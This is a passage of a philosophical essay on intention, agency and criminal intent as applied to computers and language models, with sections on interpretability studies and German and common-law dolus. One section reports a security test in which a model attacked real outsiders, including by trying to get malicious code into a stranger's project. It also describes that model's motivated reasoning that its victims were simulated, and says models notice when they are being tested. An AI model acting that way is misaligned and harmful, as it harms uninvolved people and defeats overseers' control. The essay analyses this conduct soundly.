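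But a stream that runs east down a hillside would run west if the slope faced west, and nobody thinks it flows under the aspect of going downhill. So facts about what would have happened in other circumstances can't be enough for acting under an aspect. Hauser could answer that a computer, unlike a stream, contains a program, and that someone can change what it does by putting in another disk. That is a real difference, but his answer then depends entirely on the program. Searle would say that the aim in the program is only the programmer's, and Hauser makes this objection easier to raise by explaining the robot's aims in terms of what people designed it to do.

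It is also doubtful that DOS acted under the aspect of initialising a printer, because it would have carried on in the same way if another device at the end of the cable had sent back the same signals. The aspect seems closer to "send this code through this port". This is still an aspect, so the objection doesn't refute Hauser, but programs may do much less on purpose than our names for their functions suggest. The pensions program likewise picks out triangles, not shortfalls in contributions, though the same is true of the clerk.

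Hauser ends up with three grades of action:

- Simple action requires only that something causes an effect in the right way. The wind acts in this sense when it uproots a tree.
- Voluntary action is action with an aim. Animals and small children act voluntarily, as do adults in the heat of passion, and Hauser thinks that computers do too.
- Deliberate action is the planned action of a competent adult, who is fully responsible for it in law and morality. Hauser supposes that computers don't act deliberately.

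He says that anything that acts voluntarily has at least some mental properties. Planning alone can't make an action deliberate, because a planning program also compares its options before it acts. Presumably it must also be appropriate to hold the agent responsible for what it does.

Searle warned that if we take such talk about computers literally, we will have to say that everything has a mind, since we can also say that water cleverly seeks the easiest way down a hill. Hauser thinks we can already tell literal descriptions from figurative ones. "DOS recognised the print command" sounds like a plain report, while "DOS erased my files because it hates me" is obviously a figure of speech. If Searle thinks both are figures of speech, Hauser says, he has to show it. Hauser has a point, but how literal a sentence sounds isn't very good evidence that it is literally true. People say that their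 phones are searching for a signal without having any view about whether phones have aims.

### Acts without minds

In *Movements, Actions, the Internal, & Hauser Robots*, the philosopher Keith Gunderson (1994) agrees with Hauser that programmed machines really do detect and calculate, and that they do so under aspects, but he rejects Hauser's conclusion. Because we are convinced that these machines aren't conscious, Gunderson infers that these actions don't require a mind, although both Searle and Hauser thought they did.

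The three of them can't all be right, because these claims are inconsistent:

1. Computers act in the full sense, under aspects.
2. Whatever acts in the full sense has mental properties.
3. Computers have no mental properties.

Searle holds that acting requires mental properties, so he has to deny that computers act. Gunderson rejects that requirement. Hauser accepts it and concludes that, since computers act, they have some mental properties.

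Hauser (1994) answers in *Propositional Actitudes* that what the machines do is a good reason, though not a conclusive one, to credit them with mental properties. He argues that appeals to consciousness can't override this reason, because there is too little agreement about what counts as evidence of consciousness, and the theoretical connection between consciousness and these properties is too weak. *Reaping the Whirlwind* (Hauser, 1993) makes a fuller case in reply to Stevan Harnad, who held that real thought is conscious experience and accepted that he therefore had no evidence of anyone's mind but his own. Hauser thought this conclusion was a good reason to reject that view of thought. He argues that we credit people with particular abilities because of what they can do, without first requiring every other ability. He quotes Dretske's remark that we don't deny that someone can love because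 he can't do differential calculus.

However, someone who makes consciousness the test needn't doubt that other people are conscious. I know that I am conscious, and other people have brains and histories much like mine, so I have some reason to think they are conscious too. This isn't proof, but Hauser doesn't offer proof either. The same reason doesn't extend to a computer running DOS.

Even in people, consciousness and action may be less closely linked than Gunderson's opponents assume. In *Agency and Consciousness*, Cunning (1999) argues against Searle that people sometimes act without any awareness of what they are doing. If he is right, awareness of an action isn't always part of the action. But the people he describes are conscious, so his argument doesn't show that something without consciousness could act.

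Gunderson's position raises the question of whether the pensions program, if it can stamp forms under an aspect without having a mind, can also intend to stamp them without having one. It could if Baysan is right that states such as beliefs, desires and intentions aren't mental. He argues that something without a mind could have these states, which would be impossible if they were mental. The argument is valid, but most people who are sure that a program has no mind will take that as a reason to deny that it believes anything.

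### Prediction as the test

On Dennett's view, a system has intentions if we can predict its behavior well by treating it as though it had them. He calls this way of treating a system the intentional stance. We work out what the system ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will do what makes sense given both. If the planning program's ink is running out and it wants an empty tray by five o'clock, we can predict that it will order an ink pad without knowing anything about its code.

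*Act, Aim, and Unscientific Explanation* (Hauser, 1992) helps to explain why such predictions work. A loan officer who is satisfied that a borrower intends to repay, knows what repayment involves and has the money can expect him to repay. If the borrower doesn't, he can't say that he is just the improbable person who intends to repay and doesn't. We conclude that he forgot, wasn't able to pay, or never really intended to. We revise our view of the person without questioning the principle that people do what they intend to do if they know how and are able to.

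We treat the planner in much the same way. If it leaves form 212 unstamped, we look for a jam or a false record, or we decide we were wrong about its goal. But a principle that nothing can refute seems to apply to too many things. If a stone stays where it is, we could say it wants to stay there, and if it rolls away, we could say it wanted something else. Dennett answers that the stance has to let us predict something we couldn't easily have predicted without it. We already knew that the stone would stay put and that water would run downhill, so crediting them with wants doesn't help us predict anything new.

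This answers the cases of stones and water, but not the case of the enormous lookup table that copies the planner's outputs. We can predict the table from the intentional stance as well as we can predict the planner, so by Dennett's test both should have the same intentions, even though nothing in the table works as a goal. If an intention has to be something in the system that helps to produce its behaviour, the test attributes intentions to systems that lack them. Hauser also requires more than successful prediction, because he thinks that what a computer does depends on its internal states and not on an observer's stance.

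Baker explains her disagreement with Dennett in a footnote. He says that we *may* describe any system as having beliefs and desires when it is convenient, while she says that we *must* describe some things this way, and as having first-person beliefs too, if we are to understand them. An engineer who knows the planner's code doesn't need to mention its goals, but a doctor who knew every cell in J. Johnson's brain would still need to say that Johnson had found out who he was. Dennett can reply that the engineer would miss something too, because she could predict each step from the code without noticing that all the steps serve to empty the tray.

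The original program only looks for a triangle and triggers a stamp, so there is no such pattern to miss. We can predict as much about it from "It stamps forms with triangles" as from "It wants to stamp forms with triangles", and the second description could mislead someone into expecting the program to look for another stamp when its own jams.

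## What language models show about each account

A programmer wrote the rule that the pensions program follows, but nobody wrote rules for what a language model says, even though a computer executes its code just as mechanically. As Keshet (2026) describes in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, the model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. These probabilities depend on a huge set of numbers, which developers obtain by training the model to predict the next token in text that people have written. They then typically train it further with rewards so that it acts as people prefer, as Ward (2025) notes in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*.

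Imagine that the office gives a language model the clerk's instruction sheet and a scan of each form, and lets it operate the stamp. "It follows rules" could now mean three things:

1. The hardware executes machine instructions, mostly for multiplying and adding numbers.
2. The model's output shows regularities that it learned in training, such as answering a question rather than repeating it.
3. The model acts on written instructions, such as the clerk's sheet.

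The machine instructions have nothing to do with forms or triangles. If the model overlooks a smudged triangle, the hardware has still multiplied and added correctly. The learned regularities are what Sellars called pattern-governed behaviour, like the bees' dance.

The written instructions are the only rules that the model might obey rather than merely conform to. They affect the model through more than their exact wording. The model will usually stamp the same forms if the sheet is in French, and will usually stop if someone inserts "do not" before "stamp". It can also go against the sheet, whereas the hardware departs from its machine instructions only when it is faulty. That the hardware only executes instructions is therefore no more reason to deny that the model acts than the chemistry of neurons is to deny that the clerk does. The model also applies the general instruction to a particular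 form without consulting a further instruction, which the regress arguments showed that people must do too.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

On a cognitive account, an agent has to represent what it is going to do, and the representation has to help bring the action about. A language model produces one token at a time, which raises the question of whether it represents the end of a line before it gets there. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this with rhyming couplets in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They broke down the internal activity of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku into patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts.

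In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, it wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they put in a pattern for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green", which didn't rhyme.

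Removing the "rabbit" pattern changes both the last word of the line and the words that lead up to it, whereas the module that forecast the pensions program's output had no effect on the stamping. For the length of a line, the pattern plays part of the role that Bratman gives to plans, because it settles an end and the model then finds the means. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model believes it will write "rabbit", since a pattern can represent the word without representing that the model is going to write it.

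### "Did you mean to say that?"

Asking a model what it meant to write is not a reliable way to find out. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recall an experiment in which people watched simple shapes move and saw pursuit and fear. Fluent answers invite people even more strongly to attribute mental states, and models could be imitating the explanations people constantly give of themselves in the training text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026; first released by Anthropic in October 2025) therefore changed models' internal states and checked whether their reports about themselves changed too.

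One experiment comes close to testing for practical knowledge in Anscombe's sense:

1. The model reads a sentence and has to give the first word that comes to mind.
2. The experimenter writes its answer for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread".
3. The experimenter asks whether it meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually answers that it was an accident.
4. The experimenter repeats the test, but adds the internal pattern for "bread" while the model is reading the sentence. Now the model more often answers that it meant to say "bread", and it makes up a reason why bread came to mind.

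Lindsey ran this test with 50 sentence-word pairs. The model disowned the answer less often when the added pattern was for the matching word than when it was for another word. Adding the matching pattern after the forced answer had no similar effect. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study.

The written conversation is the same with and without the added pattern, so the model can't be answering just by rereading it. Its answer depends partly on its own earlier state, which is some evidence of self-knowledge that doesn't come from observing its output. But the model is wrong when it accepts "bread" as its own, because the experimenter wrote the word. Someone thinking of bread when a friend said "bread" in a perfect imitation of his voice might make the same mistake. The shopper's knowledge guides what he puts in his basket, while the model seems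 to check afterwards whether a word matches its earlier state.

A simpler possible explanation is that the added pattern makes "bread" seem a more natural response to the sentence, without the model consulting anything like an intention. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, which shows that it hadn't misread it, but the pattern could still have made "bread" seem to fit.

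Replications and criticism have focused on another of Lindsey's experiments. He told the models that he might inject a "thought" into their processing and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and it never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the detection in large open-source models. They found that the models could notice that something was wrong without being able to identify it, and often guessed a common, concrete word such as "apple".

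*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections and asks whether they represent their own states or are only sensitive to irregularities, which they then report. *Latent Introspection* (2026), which found signs of detection in open models, describes evidence for the second explanation. Models that detect injections couldn't reliably distinguish them from matched changes to the text they were reading. Training can raise detection above 95% with no false alarms, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that it may do this by installing a mechanism for that one task.

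These criticisms matter for the cognitive account because practical knowledge is knowledge of a specific action. The clerk knows that he is stamping a form, not just that something unusual is happening. The forced-answer experiment is less vulnerable to these criticisms because its result depended on which word Lindsey injected. But it shows only that some models can sometimes draw on a record of what they were about to say.

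### Saying that it would do harm, and doing it

The best recent evidence on the volitional account comes from a July 2026 security test of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went outside the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a stranger's software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

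During that run, the model referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this explained the attack. The researchers took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code and removed the misleading descriptions. Then they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let the model continue from each version in a simulated environment. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

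With about four additions, the model already answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and against the rules. But even with all 16, it still attacked in all 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked when they would have answered, if asked, that a real person would suffer. For three of the six, this gap between answer and action mostly disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

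A defender of the will could describe this as knowledge without assent. On this description, the model is like the weak-willed smoker: it knows that the attack would hurt someone but hasn't accepted that it should therefore stop. If that is right, knowledge alone doesn't determine what an agent intends.

However, the smoker knows, while he is smoking, that he shouldn't be. In the main experiment, the model answered the question in one run and attacked in another, both from the same starting point. In the attacking run, it hadn't first said that the attack would do harm. To show that the model was like the smoker, we would need a single run in which it recognised the harm, didn't change its mind, and attacked anyway.

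The models' written reasoning contains little sign of this. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the attacking runs included explicit reasoning about real-world harm. When they did, the model often also stated that the target or its surroundings were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every step of some runs. As the task went on, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Its arguments were often bad. One was that a fair exercise would never depend on attacking a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model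 finish its task.

These results suggest that the model often didn't use its knowledge of the harm while it was attacking. Ryle's stupid chess player can recite a maxim when asked but doesn't think of it when he needs it, and the model may similarly answer a question about harm correctly without using that answer when it acts. In other runs, it seems to have reached the opposite conclusion. Neither is a clear case of an agent that knows about the harm but withholds assent to stopping. But a model's written reasoning may omit what caused its action, so these results don't rule out such cases.

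Whether this counts as knowledge depends on what a belief is. Ward distinguishes two views on which some AI systems would have beliefs. On a dispositional view, a system's beliefs depend on how it is disposed to act. Mythos 5 was disposed to answer as if the maintainer were real and to attack as if this didn't matter, so it is at best a mixed case. On a representational view, it could believe that the maintainer was real simply by having the right internal representation, whether or not that representation influenced the attack.

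Another result gives more support to the volitional account. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The model could evidently stop, and a prohibition stopped it when facts about the victim had not. The model also keeps track of its plans in the summary, so the prohibition may have worked like a change of plan, while the other additions only changed its information. This supports distinguishing what a system is set on doing from what it takes to be true. It doesn't show that the model has a will, because the planning program would also stop if an engineer wrote a prohibition into its list of plans. In the three runs where the model still attacked, it disobeyed a written instruction while the hardware executed its machine instructions as usual.

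Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated security challenges to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 in 1%. When Mythos 5 didn't try, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5's was mostly about harm or the limits of the task. If we take this reasoning at face value, Opus 5's runs are the better examples of declining a proposal. But newer Anthropic models suspected more often that someone was testing their conduct, so we can't be sure what they were responding to.

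### Is picking a token a choice?

Keshet argues that no model of this kind is morally responsible for what it does:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself.
2. An agent can commit itself only if its states have meaning for the agent itself and it can take its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models lack such states and can't take their actions as their own.
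5. So language models are not morally responsible.

Keshet holds that an intention is a commitment the agent understands as its own. Someone who intends to keep a promise can later recognise that he has broken it and answer for that. This is a volitional account with a demanding cognitive condition, because the commitment has to mean something to the person who makes it.

Most of the argument depends on premise 4. Keshet supports it with Searle's claim that handling symbols by their form doesn't produce understanding, and adds that a model's outputs come from probabilities. He is right that if a model gives different answers to the same question because it picks tokens at random, it hasn't chosen between them. But randomness isn't essential to these models. Developers can have a model always pick the most probable token, which in principle makes it give the same answer every time. In the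 couplet, the model had planned to use "rabbit" before it picked any word of the second line. If there was a choice, it was in the process that produced that plan, and Keshet's point about random picking doesn't rule that out.

Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He says that developers train models to predict the next token and that sampling plays no part in training, but in the later stage that Ward mentions, models produce outputs during training and receive rewards for them. Their behaviour therefore depends on more than how people's words tend to follow one another, though this doesn't give them intrinsic intentionality.

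He also argues against functionalism that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it, but functionalists needn't claim that it does. Keshet's better point is that a model may say in one conversation that people should keep their promises, and in another justify breaking them, without any standpoint from which it could reconcile the two. Mythos 5 fits this description well, since it responds differently when questioned and when acting. But people are inconsistent too, and researchers could test whether models can reconcile what they say with what they do.

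### Agency as a question for evidence

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, would approach the matter through such tests. He thinks a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has alternative courses of action to choose from.
- Those states control what it does.

List judges whether a system meets the conditions for agency by asking whether that assumption best explains its behaviour. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but List treats a successful explanation as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. He also quotes Levinstein and Herrmann, who say that whether AI systems have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter". A system trained only to predict text might still form beliefs because an accurate picture of the world helps it to predict.

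List argues that a computer can have alternatives as an agent, even though the state of its hardware at one moment fixes what it does next. If we describe the office's model only as having read the sheet and seen a smudged mark, that leaves open whether it will stamp the form or pass it along. A complete description of its electrical state would leave only one possibility, but a complete description of the clerk's brain might too.

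List says an intention is a state that makes a difference to what an agent does. Without it, the agent wouldn't have acted as it did, and with it, the agent would do the same in similar circumstances. This is closer to Davidson's early causal theory than to a purely cognitive or volitional account. The "rabbit" pattern seems to meet the condition, since the line changed when the researchers removed the pattern. Information that the maintainer was a real person made no difference to Mythos 5's attack, but the prohibition did. By List's test, then, we shouldn't say that concern for the maintainer controlled what Mythos 5 did, whatever it said when asked.

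However, List's test depends partly on how well we understand a system. He denies that a chess computer has free will, because we can explain it without mentioning choice, but grants it to an AI system so complex that such explanations are practically impossible. If researchers found a simple mechanical explanation of a language model, we would lose the evidence that it was an agent, even though the model had not changed. List can accept this, since evidence often turns out to be misleading. But complexity alone is weak evidence of agency, because things that are not agents, such as the weather, are also complex.

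### Scoring intention

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, want to measure intention so that regulators and developers can decide how much supervision a system needs. By "intentionality" they mean behaviour that looks intentional, not aboutness, and they don't claim that the systems are conscious or can bear legal duties. Their proposed test gives a system from 0 to 4 points on each of five scales:

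- purpose: keeping to a stable goal
- foresight: anticipating consequences
- volition: starting actions that nobody specifically asked for
- temporal commitment: keeping to a plan over time and through interruptions
- coherence: fitting means to ends, and explanations to actions

The overall score is the average. A score below 1 puts the system at level 0, and a score of 3.6 or more puts it at level 4, the highest.

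On this proposal, intention is a profile of behaviour that comes in degrees. The profile includes items from both the cognitive and the volitional accounts, but because the scores are averaged, neither kind is necessary. A system that scored 0 for volition and 4 for everything else would average (4 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4) / 5 = 3.2 and reach level 3. So would a system that scored 4 for everything except foresight. A defender of the volitional account would reject the first result, and a defender of the cognitive account should be suspicious of the second.

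"Volition" also has a different sense here, referring to initiative rather than an act of will. The clerk does only what his sheet tells him, so he would score low on volition, yet he stamps forms on purpose. List, by contrast, allows that a system that acts only when prompted can make choices while active. Initiative may still be worth measuring, because a system that starts things nobody asked for is harder to supervise.

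Chiappetta and Mahari present the test as a proposal that still needs to be tried out, and its foresight scale would need fixing. They define foresight as anticipating consequences and using those predictions to make decisions, but the descriptions of the higher scores mention only how well a system predicts. Mythos 5 could earn points on this scale by answering correctly that an attack would harm a real person, even if that answer had no effect on what it did next.

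## Knowledge and will in criminal law

Criminal courts have to reach a yes-or-no decision about whether a defendant acted intentionally. In civil-law countries, where the law rests mainly on codes, the term for criminal intent is *dolus*, and jurists usually analyse it into knowledge and will. Dutch courts, for example, may convict someone of a crime of intent only if he acted "knowingly and willingly", as de Jong (2011) explains in *Theorizing criminal intent*. But jurists disagree about whether the requirement of will adds anything. Some think that a person who knows what his act may bring about and does it anyway has all the intent the law needs.

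Suppose it were a crime to intentionally deprive someone of a pension she is entitled to. Now that the clerk knows what his stamp does, he could commit this crime with any of three grades of dolus. The last row of the table describes a state of mind that falls just short of dolus.

| | What he foresees | His attitude to it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolus directus, first degree | A wrongful refusal is possible | He aims at it | He stamps a neighbour's form in order to deprive her of her pension |
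| Dolus directus, second degree | A wrongful refusal is certain | He need not want it | He stamps a form to clear his tray, knowing that the applicant is entitled to a pension |
| Dolus eventualis | A wrongful refusal is possible | He accepts it | He thinks a mark may be only a coffee stain, but stamps because checking would make him late |
| Conscious negligence | A wrongful refusal is possible | He seriously trusts that it won't happen | He thinks a mark may be only a coffee stain, but is confident that his supervisor will catch any mistake |

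*Der subjektive Unrechtstatbestand*, a set of German teaching notes from the Institut für Kriminologie und Wirtschaftsstrafrecht, illustrates the second grade with a man who burns down his barn for the insurance money, knowing that someone inside will die. He kills with direct intent, even if he would rather the barn were empty. By this standard, Bob intends to destroy Alice's car when he burns down his garage, though by Ward and colleagues' definition he doesn't.

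The third grade, dolus eventualis, filled a gap that *The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory* traces to Paul Johann Anselm Feuerbach, the jurist who drafted the Bavarian Penal Code of 1813. Feuerbach thought that punishment exists to suppress the will to break the law, so his central case was a person who aims at the forbidden result. This left out people who merely put up with such a result. Later theorists included them by describing dolus eventualis as a will to bear the consequences if they come about.

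### The robbers and the leather strap

In 1955, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a case about two men who had planned to rob an acquaintance. They first thought of strangling him with a leather strap until he passed out, but realised this might kill him and chose a sandbag instead. When the sandbag failed to stun him, they used the strap after all, and he died. His death was extremely unwelcome to them, but the court held that they had killed him with dolus eventualis. It said that a person approves a result in the legal sense, even one he doesn't want, if he reconciles himself to it for the sake of his goal.

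On the cognitive reading, the word "approves" adds nothing here. The robbers knew that their victim might die and didn't stop, and that was enough for intent. *The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory* reads the case this way and calls it a "cognitive turn". Germany's earlier supreme court, the Reichsgericht, had looked for inner approval and had refused to find intent where it saw signs of inner disapproval. The robbers did disapprove of the death, as far as they could while they kept pulling on the strap.

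Defenders of the volitional reading can point out that the robbers knew the strap was dangerous when they rejected it in favour of the sandbag, and still knew this when they picked it up. By then they were prepared to risk more for the money. This is a good argument, but it shows only that they had decided to strangle him. Someone who holds the cognitive reading can agree that they willed the strangling and deny that intent also required an act of will directed at the death.

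Badar (2009), in *Dolus Eventualis and the Rome Statute Without It?*, sets out the main German theories and gives a second case for comparison. A driver overtakes a truck in fog. He knows that this is extremely dangerous but seriously trusts that nothing will happen, and he kills an oncoming motorcyclist. The theories sort the two cases differently:

| Theory | What dolus eventualis requires | Robbers | Driver |
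|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, as the courts apply it | Foreseeing the result as possible and reconciling oneself to it | Intent | No intent |
| Indifference | Foreseeing it as possible and not caring | No intent | No intent |
| Possibility | Recognising it as a concrete possibility | Intent | Intent |
| Probability | Considering it likely | Intent | Depends on how likely he thought it |

The possibility and probability theories do not require an element of will. Supporters of the possibility theory argue that recognising the danger should stop the offender, so he deserves punishment for an intentional crime if he goes ahead. Badar objects that this leaves no distinction between dolus eventualis and conscious negligence. The distinction matters in the driver's case because few people would say that he killed the motorcyclist on purpose.

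However, the driver's trust may itself be a belief. If he is convinced as he pulls out that the road is clear, he no longer considers a crash a real possibility, and a cognitive theory can acquit him too. If he only hopes that the road is clear, he is much more like the robbers, who also hoped. German courts draw the line roughly here. According to a 2016 ruling in HRRS, an online journal of German criminal law, an offender lacks the will if he trusted "seriously and not only vaguely" that nobody would die. Serious trust presumably needs grounds, and having grounds to think that something won't happen looks like a matter of knowledge.

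The same ruling requires courts to examine knowledge and will separately. A drunk or enraged attacker may lack the knowledge because he doesn't realise that he is endangering a life. Another may realise it and still lack the will. But courts can't observe either element. Badar reports that courts readily infer that someone accepted a bad outcome if he did something extremely dangerous and can't realistically claim to have expected a good one.

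The International Criminal Court went further in 2007, in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader charged with using child soldiers. A chamber of the court held that its statute covers dolus eventualis, and explained how to prove that a suspect accepted a result:

- If the risk was substantial, his acceptance follows from his awareness of the risk and his decision to act anyway.
- If the risk was low, he must have clearly or expressly accepted that the result might occur.

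In the first situation, the chamber officially requires will but accepts knowledge as proof of it. Only in the second does it require separate proof of will. Another chamber ruled in 2009 that the statute excludes dolus eventualis entirely.

A later German case suggests that the will can matter even when the offender knows the danger. The defendant had unprotected sex knowing that he might infect his partner with HIV, which was then life-threatening. The Federal Court of Justice held that he had no intent to kill. It assumed that people must overcome a natural threshold before they decide to take a life, and found that he hadn't. *The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory* concludes that the decision fits the old approval theory and not the cognitive reading of the leather-strap case. The decision does seem hard to explain otherwise, since the defendant, like the robbers,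 knew of the danger and went on.

### Harm that is virtually certain

The common law of England and the United States has no dolus eventualis. Taylor (2004), in *Concepts of intention in German criminal law*, points out that German law counts as intention some cases that a common lawyer would call recklessness, which means consciously taking an unreasonable risk.

The leading English case is *R v Woollin*, which the House of Lords decided in 1998. A father had lost his temper and thrown his baby son onto a hard surface, killing him. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intent if the father had realised there was a substantial risk of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this was too low a standard. Where causing harm wasn't the defendant's purpose, a jury may find that he intended it only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and he appreciated that it was.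 (The German robbers might still have been guilty of murder in England, but for intending a serious injury, not for accepting a death.)

In the standard example of what lawyers call oblique intent, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers and would be delighted if they all survived, but he knows they will die if the bomb goes off. On Bratman's theory, he foresees their deaths without intending them, but a jury may still find that he intended to kill them.

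The word "may" leaves it unclear whether foreseeing a virtual certainty is a kind of intention or only evidence of one. If it is only evidence, it is hard to say what it is evidence of in this case, because we already know that the bomber's purpose was to get the money and that he had no hidden wish to kill. The rule seems to let the jury treat him like a man who meant to kill, because he deserves it just as much.

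A test based on certainty must also specify what has to be certain. Suppose the bomber knows that his detonator works only one time in ten. Deaths are unlikely when he plants the bomb but virtually certain if it explodes. English law reformers therefore proposed asking whether the harm would occur if the defendant succeeded in his purpose. By that test the bomber intends the deaths, which avoids the strange result that he could escape a murder charge by using a less reliable detonator.

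### Intent in a trading program

Some conduct is criminal only because of the intention behind it. In American financial markets, for instance, traders may cancel their orders, but they may not place an order they already intend to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. A bank could train a program to trade by rewarding it for profits, and the program might learn to spoof even though nobody at the bank had thought of it. To decide whether the program had spoofed, we would need a definition of intent that applies to programs.

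One definition modelled on the common law says that a program directly intends a result if

1. it could have done something else,
2. it can observe or infer the result,
3. by its own estimate, its action can bring the result about, and
4. it aims at the result.

The fourth condition is the hard one, and the definition includes a test for it: the program aims at a result if it would have acted differently had that action been unable to achieve the result. This is close to Ward and colleagues' idea of guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent acts differently. The test also explains why a high rate of cancelled orders doesn't prove spoofing. The program may have aimed to fill every order and cancelled them because prices moved. Cancelling wasn't its aim if it would have placed the same orders without being able to cancel them.

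A result that is a necessary step towards the aim also counts as directly intended. Suppose a video recommendation program has learned that some users stay much longer on the site when they are upset. If it can keep them there only by upsetting them, it intends to upset them. If their distress is instead an almost certain by-product, it intends the distress obliquely, as the bomber intends the deaths.

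The definition of oblique intent contains an exception for results that the agent is trying to prevent. A surgical robot may operate on a patient who will almost certainly die during the operation but has no chance without it. The robot doesn't obliquely intend his death, since its aim is his survival. But the exception is too narrow to cover a father who throws his child from the window of a burning house, knowing that the fall will injure her badly. He aims to save her life rather than to prevent the injury, so under the definition he obliquely intends the injury. We could keep the definition and say that he does intend it but has an excellent justification. An algorithm that never obliquely intended an injury would then have to leave the child in the fire.

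### Could a machine have dolus?

In *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, Lagioia and Sartor (2019) say that to have knowledge, an agent must perceive its surroundings, combine what it perceives into a picture of the situation, and predict what will happen next. They think some systems can do all three, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which read the position on the board and worked out its opponent's likely replies. For will, they rely on the belief-desire-intention design, in which a plan the program has selected counts as an intention.

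This covers a machine's aims, but dolus eventualis requires something more. Suppose the planning program in the pensions office estimates a probability of 0.8 that a smudged mark is a triangle, and 0.2 that it is a coffee stain on the form of someone entitled to a pension. Its engineers have set the value of a correct stamp at 1 and of a wrongful refusal at −3. Stamping then has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, while passing the form along has a value of 0, so the program stamps the form.

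If the program's records count as knowledge, it has dolus eventualis on the possibility theory, and arguably on the approval theory too. Badar reports that in Italian law a person wills even an unlikely harm if he has accepted it in exchange for reaching his goal, and the program gave the harm a negative value and acted anyway.

If the engineers had instead set the value of a wrongful refusal at 0, the program would stamp even more readily. Yet it would no longer be accepting a harm, because its calculation would not include one. It would be odd if giving the victims less weight made a machine's will more innocent. The Egyptian jurist Abou el Magd Aly Eisa avoids this result by treating indifference to a foreseen harm as a way of accepting it. That seems right for a person, who could have cared, but it is less clear that a program is indifferent to a harm merely because its engineers gave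 that harm no weight.

Lagioia and Sartor also suggest a way around the problem of proof. Criminal law often presumes that people who act with full awareness intend the highly likely results of their actions. Feuerbach's code similarly presumed that people intended the necessary results of their actions, unless clear evidence showed otherwise. Since some AI systems calculate the likely results of their actions and keep records of these calculations, the same presumption could apply to them.

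However, the presumption works for people because we already know much about what they usually want. If a man pushes somebody off a roof, we needn't wonder whether he had some unusual reason and meant no harm. We have no such background knowledge about an unfamiliar program. If we presume that it intends whatever it predicts, we in effect drop the requirement of will, so the presumption can't help to show that machines meet that requirement.

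In 2014, some artists gave an online bot called the Random Darknet Shopper $100 in bitcoin a week to buy one item at random from an illegal marketplace. Its purchases included ten ecstasy pills, which the artists displayed at an exhibition in Switzerland. The police seized the bot and the pills, but the prosecutor later dropped the case because of the public interest in the questions the artwork raised. The bot picked at random and apparently had no concept of a drug, so it lacked dolus on either theory. The artists, however, had dolus eventualis about the purchase if they foresaw that the bot might buy drugs and accepted this.

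### Does a machine even act?

For Lagioia and Sartor, the outward part of a crime doesn't include any mental state, so the bot can at least perform that part. This is harder to claim under Czech law. Fenyk (2026), in *Freedom of Will as a Prerequisite for Criminal Liability*, explains that the will enters Czech criminal law in three places. Intent requires the offender to wish for the result or at least be aware of it, sanity requires him to be able to control himself, and Czech lawyers understand conduct itself as the outward expression of a will. A system without a will therefore doesn't perform even the outward part of the crime when it buys drugs, just as a sleepwalker wouldn't.

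Fenyk concludes that AI systems can't be directly liable, and that the law should look to the people who create, control and monitor them. He regards the will as a function of consciousness, which he says these systems completely lack. But he also describes more modest theories of responsibility, including one developed by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It holds that a person is responsible if he acts on a mechanism that is his own and that responds to reasons, even if earlier causes determined everything he did. Lagioia and Sartor use this theory to reach a different conclusion, that a system could respond to reasons well enough for criminal law if it understood the facts, the rules that applied to it and the penalties for breaking them.

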